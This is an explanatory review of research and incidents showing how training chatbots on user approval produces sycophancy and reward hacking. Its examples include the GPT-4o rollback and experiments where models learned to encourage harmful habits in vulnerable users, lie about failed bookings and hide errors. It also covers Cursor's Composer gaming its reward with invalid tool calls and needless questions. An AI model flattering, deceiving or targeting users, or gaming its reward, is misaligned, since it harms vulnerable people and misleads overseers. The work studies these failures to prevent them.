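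This fits the invented example, in which adding a new reward changes which answer scores highest even though nobody weakened the old rewards. But OpenAI has not published the weights, described what the primary signal rewards, or reported how the same update would have behaved without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Its account is plausible and comes from the people with the best access to the evidence, but it can't show how much each change contributed.

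### Why OpenAI's tests missed the problem

OpenAI had run automated tests, safety tests, hands-on trials by its own experts and a trial with a small group of users, but none of these led it to stop the launch.

The automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance, and its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. But the company had not turned either into a launch test. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

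The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A flattering model could pass these tests easily, because it may do most harm to people who ask sincere questions. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, found that a test based on refusals is a poor substitute for a test of flattery. With two different sets of protective instructions, the models scored almost the same on refusals, at 99.90% and 99.39%. But their average sycophancy scores differed, at 1.16 and 1.42, compared with 2.21 without any protection. The audit covered only one family of models, though there is no obvious reason why refusal tests would measure flattery any better in others.

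The trial with users was an A/B test, in which some people get the new version while others keep the old one. OpenAI judges these trials by measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. But it had also trained the new model on thumbs ratings, so if the model had learned to earn them through flattery, that flattery would have looked like an improvement in the trial. OpenAI later wrote that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect the problem in enough detail.

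Meta's heart predictor would have the same weakness if it were used as a launch test. Han and colleagues suggest using it to block versions that users would like less, but only together with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. If it were the only test, a model could pass because of the behaviour that those checks should catch.

The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The company launched the model anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called that decision wrong.

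Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI said in its statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. Both accounts can be true if the team's discussion never became a formal test result, but the employees' account suggests that the company had a clearer warning than its statement implies.

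Their reporting also suggests that approval can shape a model without being part of the reward. Engineers created many candidate versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on users. HH stood out because people preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. Choosing a release this way selects for approval. If several candidates pass the safety tests, developers may release the one that flatters users most, even if they never trained on thumbs-up ratings.

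### How much the thumbs data explains

Critics focused on the new reward signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, noted that this was apparently the first time the company had used thumbs data as an additional reward. He considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, was surprised that OpenAI had not used the ratings this way earlier, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

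The ratings may not have been new to training, however. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it teaches its models to apply its principles partly by "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback". Perhaps it had previously used the ratings in some other way, and the April update made them a separate reward. The update may also have changed how much they counted. OpenAI wrote that it "focused too much on short-term feedback", which could describe either change.

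Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. This simpler diagnosis supports the critics, but it comes from a short summary of an internal investigation, and OpenAI's public account attributes the problem to several changes.

OpenAI replaced HH with an earlier model from late March, known internally as GG. Chief executive Sam Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant giving up progress in maths, science and coding. So the reward signal added in April probably made an existing problem worse. It can't have created the problem, unless OpenAI had already been using ratings in a similar way.

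Researchers disagree about the remedy. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that developers should never use signals from users in reinforcement learning. In his view, a model trained on user metrics will learn to manipulate people, whereas one that cheats on a maths reward gives a technically correct but useless answer. Fortune (2025) also reported that experts saw no easy fix, since research suggested that fully solving the problem would require more substantial changes to how developers build and train models. Removing thumbs ratings would not be enough if developers still chose between model versions by how much users liked them.

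OpenAI first responded by saying it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This might help with advice that pleases at first and disappoints a week later. But the standard measures of long-term satisfaction may reward some of the same behaviour. Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to stay, and OpenAI's trial users came back more often to HH. A user who returns every day may be getting useful help or have become attached to constant praise.

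Later events also suggest a tension between safety and user approval. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and outside researchers found that it handled mental health crises better. Some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. OpenAI faced intense competition at the time and had set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

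Many of the complaints that led OpenAI to act on the flattery, though, came from users who described what was wrong with the model. From a thumbs-down, OpenAI would have learned only that something had displeased them. Reading what users write about a model may therefore be the quickest way to detect this kind of failure, even if training directly on their ratings makes the failure more likely.

### Unsafe validation and lost refusals

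The GPT-4o incident is strong evidence that an update that rewards user approval can make a model more sycophantic, and that a major developer can miss the change. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators" to look better without giving better answers, which is close to the definition of reward hacking. The update also made the model less safe, because reinforcing a distressed person's anger or encouraging a reckless decision can be harmful even when nobody has asked for anything forbidden.

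OpenAI published no refusal or harmfulness rates for the versions before and after the update, so the GPT-4o case does not document a loss of refusals. The updated version, HH, passed the company's safety tests, which focused on malicious users, so a very large drop in refusals of openly harmful requests seems unlikely. A small drop like the one at Meta could have gone unnoticed or fallen within whatever limit the company allowed.

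A lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager, does concern lost refusals, but it attributes them to a change in OpenAI's guidelines. Raine had been talking to ChatGPT about suicide since March 2025, before the April update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family, and eventually gave him practical help with a suicide method. TIME reports that OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse conversations about self-harm outright. Before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, the company changed the guidelines to say that the model "should not change or quit the conversation" but also must not encourage or enable self-harm. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, calls the new rules contradictory and says that OpenAI deliberately relaxed its safeguards to increase engagement.

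A test that counted refusals before and after this change could have recorded a sharp fall even if user ratings had played no part in the change. Not every lost refusal would have been a mistake, because someone in distress may be better off with a careful conversation than a flat refusal, provided the model never helps them hurt themselves. To distinguish harmful replies from helpful ones, a test would have to examine what the model said when it no longer refused.

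OpenAI also acknowledged, after Raine's parents sued, that its safeguards could "degrade" during long conversations. This can happen without any change to the weights, so it is a separate problem from retraining. It also makes individual tragedies weak evidence about any one update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including three who died, but HH was the default model for only a few days.

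State governments have since based lawsuits partly on OpenAI's admissions. PPC Land reports that Florida's complaint, filed in June 2026, cites OpenAI's statement about the April update and presents sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o, whereas OpenAI describes it as a mistake. The complaint also cites an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight more states sued in October. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, while appearing agreeable and compassionate to vulnerable users. OpenAI responded that it has built in protections for children and will continue to improve them.

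Proving these allegations would establish how ChatGPT behaved, but not that thumbs ratings caused the behaviour. To test the cause, OpenAI would need to train the April update again without the thumbs reward and compare the two models on the same sincere requests, both harmful and harmless.

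## Repeated training on approval and the targeting of vulnerable users

At Meta and OpenAI, user approval was one reward among several, and the published results each concern a single update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when approval is the only reward and training goes on for many rounds. They optimized chat models that had already been through safety training for user ratings until the ratings stopped rising. Other language models played the users, because using real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

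### A loop of conversations, ratings and updates

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. Each round had four steps:

1. The current model holds 160 conversations per environment, each starting from an opening message it has not seen before.
2. A second language model, prompted to take the user's point of view, rates the answers from 1 to 10.
3. The ten best-rated conversations, a sixteenth of the total, count as thumbs-up and the ten worst as thumbs-down. The rest play no part in training.
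4. An update with KTO makes the answers in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. The updated model then starts the next round.

KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits this kind of data better than DPO does, because a user who taps thumbs-up has usually seen only one answer, not a pair. For each labelled answer y to a prompt x, KTO first computes how much more likely the model in training, π, makes that answer than the reference model π₀ does:

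r = log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)

It then compares r with z, an estimate of the KL divergence, or the average r of the model's own answers. Leaving out the weights that balance the two groups, training minimizes

1 − σ( β(r − z) ) for a good answer, and 1 − σ( β(z − r) ) for a bad one

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A good answer therefore has to become more likely by a wider margin than the model's answers in general, and a bad one has to fall behind. Because the curve flattens at both ends, an answer that has already moved a long way has little further effect on the weights.

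The selection in step 3 can greatly amplify rare behaviour. A type of answer that appears in 1% of conversations has an 80% chance of turning up at least once in 160 conversations. If users like it more than any other type, it will make up 16% of the thumbs-up examples on average. This may help explain why, to the researchers' surprise, harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds even though the original model rarely showed any and the method finds new behaviour only through random sampling.

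KTO does not seem essential. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues fine-tuned the model to imitate only the best-rated conversations and got similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

### What the models learned in four settings

The researchers built four settings in which they expected approval and good behaviour to conflict. In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user gave "gameable" feedback, meaning a harmful answer could earn a good rating. The table gives the average rating before and after training in each setting.

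| Setting | Situation | What the model learned | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants approval for a harmful habit, such as drug use, theft or violence | To encourage the habit | 4.3 → 8.6 |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim success, hide the error or talk the user out of booking | 2.9 → 8.3 |
| Advice on actions | An undecided user asks whether to try something harmful | To play down the risks | 8.4 → 9.5 |
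| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals their ideology | To agree, however extreme the view | 6.8 → 9.6 |

The ratings show only that training achieved its goal. To measure harm in the advice setting, the researchers counted how often the simulated user went ahead with the harmful action. In the other three settings, they had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations. Harm rose in all four.

The retrained model gave some extreme answers. When a chef recovering from heroin addiction asked about taking a small dose before a food critic's visit, the model called it a great idea. It told a transplant patient that skipping one dose of anti-rejection medicine wouldn't make much difference. In the booking setting, it confirmed a table for an anniversary dinner even though the reservation system was down.

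The training mostly made the model's advice more harmful and less honest rather than weakening its refusals, since few of the users asked for forbidden information. Some cases come close to a failure to refuse, though. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered taking medicine from work to sell, the model praised the plan and added advice on how to avoid being noticed.

Models sometimes applied what they learned in one setting to another. The model trained to give advice on actions had not been trained on bookings, but its average rating on them was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the original model, because it had started to lie about bookings too. Training on bookings, however, slightly lowered the model's ratings in therapy talk.

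Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Problematic behaviour also increased significantly in these models, even though the researchers had spent less effort tuning the training for them.

### Harming 2% of users and treating the rest well

Real users of a therapy chatbot would not all reward it for encouraging them to take drugs, and many would prefer honest advice. The researchers therefore mixed gameable users with others who rated appropriate answers highly. The model also received notes on each user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might store. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

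Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating the rest appropriately. In one comparison, a restaurant owner admitted to shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as open to feedback, the model praised his honesty and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When the notes described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, the model told him to yell more often.

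The ratings show why this policy is rewarded. The table combines several models' average ratings to estimate what ratings three policies would receive if 2% of users were gameable. For the policy of giving everyone good advice, it uses the original model's rating from gameable users and the 2% model's rating from the others.

| Policy | Rating from gameable users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average |
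|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 4.30 | 7.14 | 7.08 |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Harmful advice for gameable users only | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

Targeting earns only 0.04 points more on average than good advice for everyone, so a developer watching overall satisfaction would hardly notice the difference. But among gameable users, it earns 2.2 points more. If p is the share of gameable users, h their rating of harmful advice and g their rating of good advice, the overall gain is

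p × (h − g)

This is positive however small p is, as long as gameable users prefer the harmful advice and the model can distinguish them from other users. Behaving well with everyone else does not reduce the approval the model receives.

A model that can't be sure who it is talking to has to weigh the two outcomes. With the ratings in the table, and q as the chance that a user is gameable, harmful advice pays only if

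q × (8.61 − 4.30) > (1 − q) × (7.14 − 1.42)

or when q is above about 57%. Good evidence about a user can therefore make harmful advice profitable even when very few users would reward it.

An incentive for a behaviour doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it. When only 2% of users were gameable, training raised their ratings about half as much as training on gameable users alone did. The number of gameable conversations probably matters more than their share, as was true of poisoned examples in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

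The cue that identifies a gameable user can be arbitrary. In further tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the only difference between the two groups was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the gameable users faster than when the notes called them gullible. The researchers suggest that a word like "gullible" may at first make a safety-trained model more careful.

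The model didn't need notes either, because it could pick up on differences in how users described their problems. When the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, it made more mistakes, though a second turn of conversation helped. In these cases, about 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users. Poor targeting therefore exposes other users to harm without protecting the vulnerable ones.

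This resembles the backdoors that attackers plant with poisoned data, except that nobody intended it and the trigger is a type of user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show in the preprint of the same paper that the trigger can be small. When a user with no recorded traits asked about trying methamphetamine, a retrained model strongly advised against it. When the researchers added two lines describing the user as dependent on the chatbot and inclined to treat its words as absolute truth, the model recommended the drug.

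### Safety data and filters that did not solve the problem

Williams and colleagues found that continuing safety training alongside the training on ratings did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. They took these examples from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, two public collections of human judgments about harmful and harmless answers. The examples likely had little effect because they covered different situations. A model can learn to answer the safety prompts well and still encourage a gambler who wants encouragement. Similarly, Meta's separate safety prompts did not directly offset the reward for hearts on ordinary traffic.

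The researchers also tried removing harmful conversations before each update, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested four versions of this filter:

- a simple judgment of whether the chatbot's answers were harmful;
- the same judgment guided by a long list of principles;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with everything above 2 discarded;
- the simple judgment, but with the rejected conversations added to the thumbs-down examples.

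Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining the last two didn't add up their benefits.

In therapy talk and politics, the judge was good at spotting harmful answers, and the conversations it let through were much less harmful than average. Yet the model learned to produce answers the judge would reject. Among borderline conversations, the more encouraging ones presumably earned better ratings, and the model generalized from them to more extreme encouragement. A developer therefore can't assume training is safe just because each example looks acceptable. The result also suggests that the judge would be more useful if it kept checking answers after release, when it could block many of the harmful ones.

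In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the problematic behaviour, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive. With the filter in place, the model stopped lying about bookings and began to discourage users from making them. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. After the ticket tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film or a trailer first. Nothing in that answer is clearly false, but it doesn't tell the user that the tool failed.

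In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole. A filter removes one kind of manipulation but leaves the incentive in place, so another kind may appear that is harder to detect. The booking results support this for one shift, from lying to steering, but they don't show that the behaviour would keep getting subtler as a developer improved the filter.

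### Benchmarks that missed the change

Because harmful behaviour carried over between some settings, the researchers expected standard tests to detect it. They used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. One sycophancy test measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user suggests which answer is right or wrong. The other measures how much the model's feedback on a piece of work shifts when the user claims to like it, dislike it or have written it. The toxicity test measures the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

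| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

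The tests showed some change in the politics model and in the therapy model trained only on gameable users. But the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original, and the one that encouraged harmful actions scored better on all three tests. The model trained with added safety data also scored better than the original on all three, with the lowest scores of any model for sycophancy in answers and for toxicity. A developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked, but the model was still harmful in therapy conversations.

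None of the three tests measures refusals of harmful requests, so the results do not show whether a refusal test would have detected the change. A refusal test would probably miss the targeting if nothing in its prompts marked the user as gameable. To find this behaviour, a developer would have to test the model on conversations like those it was trained on, including the notes about users.

Reading the model's reasoning is another possible check. In the preprint, Williams and colleagues asked retrained models to think in a private scratchpad before answering. The models rarely wrote down a plainly harmful motive and mostly argued that the harmful advice was good for the user, so a search for malicious intent alone would have missed most of the harmful behavior. In one extreme case, the model advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts, even though the scratchpad stated that thousands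 of doctors were certain it would kill the user. The researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

### How far the simulations apply to real users

An obvious objection is that the researchers built in the result they got. According to the prompts in the preprint, a gameable user with a spending problem "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". In the therapy and advice settings, the rating model was also told that users hate answers that refuse to engage with them. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a harmful action always enjoyed it at first.

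Williams and colleagues accept that parts of this are unrealistic, and say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it would be. They argue that only a small minority of users need to give gameable feedback, and that there are good reasons to expect some will. People like to have their views confirmed, often rate an answer before its consequences appear, and can't see everything a chatbot does. A few may also reward harmful behaviour on purpose.

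Evidence from real users supports this part of the reply. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic advice. In the thumbs data from Claude, approval was above average when users had come to hold a false belief. The argument for the booking setting requires an even weaker assumption, because anyone who can't see the error may thank the chatbot for a booking it never made.

The reply is less convincing about whether a commercial system would learn to target people. The 2% is a share of users in conversations about a harmful habit, which are a small part of a general chatbot's traffic. The simulator also rated every conversation and followed fixed preferences, while real ratings are sparse and inconsistent. If people left hearts as rarely as they do on Meta AI, a million therapy-style conversations with 2% gameable users would yield only about 20 hearts from those users. Most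 developers also combine approval with other rewards, which could reduce the reward for harmful advice. The experiment is strong evidence that the incentive exists and that training can lead a model to exploit it, but it doesn't show how much real feedback that would take.

Williams and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen and colleagues, as evidence from real raters. In that study, models trained on human feedback learned to mislead evaluators into approving incorrect answers to factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues regard this as a conservative estimate of what training on user feedback could do, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual annotator who rates it. The study is good evidence that models can learn to deceive real raters, but it provides little evidence about targeting, which depends on knowing something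 about the person.

They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback. One of these platforms was run by Chai Research, which had published a paper on training chatbots for engagement. This pattern is suggestive at most, because companion chatbots may also attract more vulnerable users, and nobody has shown that the training caused the behaviour.

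### Later tests on other models

Two studies from 2026 tested when this kind of training leads to harm. Both used simulated users and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted the therapy, advice and politics settings for 11 older open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were gameable. They measured how much more harmful each model's answers to gameable users were than its answers to other users, and used the largest gap during training.

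Larger models showed less of this targeting in therapy talk (rank correlation with size −0.84) but more in the advice and politics settings (0.81 and 0.72). In therapy talk, models could also earn high ratings with safe answers, for example by using a better tone, and larger models were better at finding such answers. Further experiments found that the difference between settings was partly due to whether the model played a therapist and whether it had to infer the user's wishes. With only 11 models from a few families, the effect of size is hard to separate from other differences, but these results give no reason to expect larger models to be safer in general.

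Existing safety tests were mostly poor at predicting which models would become harmful. How well a model resisted jailbreaks before training had almost no relation to how much it later targeted users. A sycophancy test did better in the advice setting, where models that were less sycophantic at the start showed less targeting. Checking early in training can also mislead, as with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that showed no increase in targeting in therapy conversations for the first half of training, then showed more targeting than the two smaller Qwen models.

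The training method may matter too. Williams and colleagues picked the best ten of 160 conversations, so a single unusual answer could enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same prompt, and if none is harmful, training has no harmful answer to reinforce. They found that a model's original safety training provided some protection under this method, but that training on answers the model had not written itself bypassed that protection.

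Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, examined what happens when the model can't see what each user wants. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on emotional conversations with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The reward was the user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. They varied the share of users who wanted this validation from 0 to 50%, then tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half of them by people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault.

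The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged, at 34 to 36%. The figure rose by about 3 to 4 points for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, depending on which of the two main judges labelled the answers. A third, more lenient judge found a smaller rise.

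The retrained models could still tell the two groups of posters apart about as well as before, but they sided with both groups more often. Asking for honesty reduced this increase only slightly. Across the models trained with about a quarter or half validation-seekers, the rate of siding with at-fault posters rose 11 points for those who asked to be told if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made no request.

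This happened even though validation-seekers never made up more than half of the users. By the earlier calculation, a model that couldn't tell users apart should have needed a larger share of them before harmful advice earned more reward overall. But that calculation uses ratings from a different setting and assumes that every user's preferences count fully. Here, the model rarely wrote critical answers during training, so users who would have welcomed criticism seldom had the chance to reward it.

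When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the result looked much more like the targeting that Williams and colleagues had found. At least 96% of the time, the model sided with posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. When other posters were at fault, it sided with them less often than the original model had.

Scores on standard sycophancy tests again changed little, by about 0.04 at most for the Qwen models, while the rate at which the same models sided with at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points. The controlled experiments mainly used one small model and one user simulator, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. Among publicly released models trained for empathy, five of the six usable ones sided with at-fault posters who had asked for honesty more often than the models they were built from did, although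 these models differed in other ways too.

Whether a real product develops a general shift towards agreement or targets particular users may depend on how much the model knows about its users. In the conversations simulated by Zhang and colleagues, the opening message was a poor predictor of what the user wanted, which favours a general shift. A memory feature or a long conversation gives the model more information about the user, which makes targeting easier. A developer can detect a general shift by testing ordinary requests from people who are in the wrong, but finding targeted harm requires giving the model the same request with different information about the user.

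## Models updated continuously from live use

Williams and colleagues trained their models in rounds until the ratings stopped rising. A company that retrains on live traffic every few hours has no such end point. Users' reactions to each version become training data for the next, which builds on what the previous version learned. Small errors can therefore accumulate, and the developer has less time to find them. Frequent retraining also has advantages. The data come from use of the current model, which tends to reduce forgetting, and the developer can correct a bad change within hours.

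### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's coding model, Composer, is the best-documented commercial example. Jackson and colleagues described its training on live use in March 2026, after the company had used the same technique on Tab, its autocomplete model. The main reason they give for this training is that Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully but can't simulate the programmer's behavior as well.

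Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from people using the current checkpoint. It needs that much data because users' reactions are a noisy signal. Before releasing a new checkpoint, the company runs automated tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The first two measures are close to what the training rewards, so they mainly show that the training worked as intended. Refusals matter for a coding model because people can ask it for malware, but Jackson and colleagues report no refusal or harmfulness rates and don't say whether the tests include harmful requests.

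### Two reward hacks and the users who might expose them

Composer learned to exploit its reward in at least two ways. One involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. In a hypothetical scheme where success scores 1 and failure scores −1, a model with probability p of success can expect 2p − 1 from an honest attempt, while an invalid call always scores 0. The invalid call is therefore the better choice whenever p is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

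A safety filter could create a similar loophole. If users' complaints count against refusals, but the filter discards every conversation in which the model complied with a harmful request, then training penalizes the model for refusing harmful requests but not for complying with them.

The other hack was to ask needless questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask for clarification instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward led it to ask more often than necessary. The company noticed that the share of responses with edits had fallen and changed the reward. This hack made the model less willing to act, so live training doesn't always push a model towards doing whatever users ask.

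Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any part of the system that collects and scores the data. But they argue that it is also harder to hide, because real users want their work done and react badly when it isn't, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. They say each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" if the reward reflects what users want.

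That argument works best for failures that users notice and dislike. Someone who accepts code with a hidden security flaw may keep it for months, and the model will be rewarded for the edit. Someone who asks for malware and gets it has no reason to complain. Even the needless questions were found through a statistic that Cursor was already monitoring. If the model began refusing fewer harmful requests, measures of user satisfaction would not reveal the problem and might improve.

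### How small changes add up

Frequent updates can also weaken the protection that a KL penalty provides. Suppose each update measures the penalty against the previous version, and user approval makes the reward for complying with a certain kind of harmful request higher than the reward for refusing by an amount δ. By Lambert's formula, each update multiplies the odds of compliance by exp(δ/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. After n updates, the factor is

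exp( nδ/β )

This is the same as a single update with a penalty one nth as strong. If δ/β is 0.04, a model that complies with 1% of these requests will comply with 1.04% after one update and 36% after 100, which would take three weeks at five hours per update. A developer would need about a million harmful test prompts per version to reliably detect the increase from the first update.

The example assumes that each update reaches the optimum, users' preferences stay the same, and no other reward opposes them. Measuring the penalty against a fixed model would limit the drift, and comparing each version with the original release would reveal it. Jackson and colleagues don't mention a KL penalty, and they describe their tests as a check that the new version is no worse than the previous one. Such a check can miss a gradual decline if each step is too small to detect.

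The protection that Eshuijs and colleagues found in on-policy training depends on the model rarely giving harmful answers. If one version gives harmful answers more often, the next version's training data will contain more of them, and the protection will weaken.

### Nightly lessons from polite users

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran a loop of this kind for up to a simulated year. Across 127 runs, small Qwen3 models handled tasks by day, and each night Kongsilp fine-tuned them on the attempts a judge had accepted. Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online store where the model scores up to 100 for buying what a shopper asked for. The runs differed mainly in who judged the attempts.

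When the judge knew the true outcome, the average score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. In five year-long runs, the model also saw the shopper's comments when judging itself. Its average score peaked at 52, was back at its starting level of 15 within two weeks, and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp then had a separate model judge from the shopper's reaction whether an attempt had succeeded. One version of this judge mistook politeness for approval. In three of the five runs with that version, scores collapsed to between 0 and 3 after the first night, when the shopping model had learned from one to three attempts in which it bought nothing and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying.

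An improved judge first checked whether the shopper had given a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of the five runs that used it stayed close to the true-outcome runs for two weeks, and the fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up. By day 60, the other four had also declined, to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp could not explain this decline.

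Even a model that understood users correctly could be misled by their feedback when they couldn't see the results of its work. In a customer-service test, the agent changed bookings and orders in a database that the simulated customers never saw. They often thanked it sincerely for tasks it had failed, and 80% of the conversations it learned from were failures of this kind. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks that the larger model completed fell from 23% to 4%. Misleading thanks did not cause all of that decline, because training on true outcomes also lowered the share, to 13%.

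These results measure competence rather than safety. On WebShop, a collapse mostly meant that the model stopped completing purchases. Some of the airline tasks in the customer-service test did require the agent to refuse a request, but Kongsilp doesn't report those separately. The models were also tiny, and the runs that used shoppers' reactions trained on at most six lessons the first night, so one mistake could dominate the training. A single bad example would matter much less to a company with billions of tokens of feedback, but a consistent bias, such as users thanking agents for work they can't check, could still affect its models. Users whose harmful requests are met may also be sincerely and correctly satisfied, so even a perfect reading of their reactions would teach the model to comply.

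### Harmful actions by agents that learn from memory

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly measured the safety of agents that save notes on completed tasks and retrieve the three most relevant notes for each new one. The agents built up notes from harmless tasks only, then received harmful tasks. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that the agents carried out on BrowserART, a test of web-browsing agents. The last column shows the results when the researchers replaced the notes with extra general instructions of the same length.

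| Model | Before | With notes | With extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer prompt therefore explains little of the increase. The percentages are whole numbers, so the test probably had about 100 tasks, and Claude's rise on its own could be due to chance, but the pattern was consistent. When the agents used a fixed set of notes instead, the rate rose for all seven models on all three safety tests.

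Zhao and colleagues tested household agents every 20 steps as the agents accumulated notes. The rate of harmful actions rose sharply at first and then levelled off. It did not return to its original level in any model, and safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps.

The likely cause is that the notes described how to complete tasks, not when to refuse. The more notes an agent retrieved, the more often it acted unsafely. Part of the increase reflects greater ability, since in some cases the notes mainly helped the agent format its commands correctly, so it could complete a harmful task it had previously tried and failed to do. This explained 39% of Claude's newly unsafe cases in the household test, but most other figures were much lower.

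The agents' weights never changed, and deleting the notes would restore the original behaviour, so the study is only indirect evidence about retraining. But the notes, like ordinary fine-tuning data, consist mostly of examples of completing tasks, and fine-tuning on such examples can also weaken refusals.

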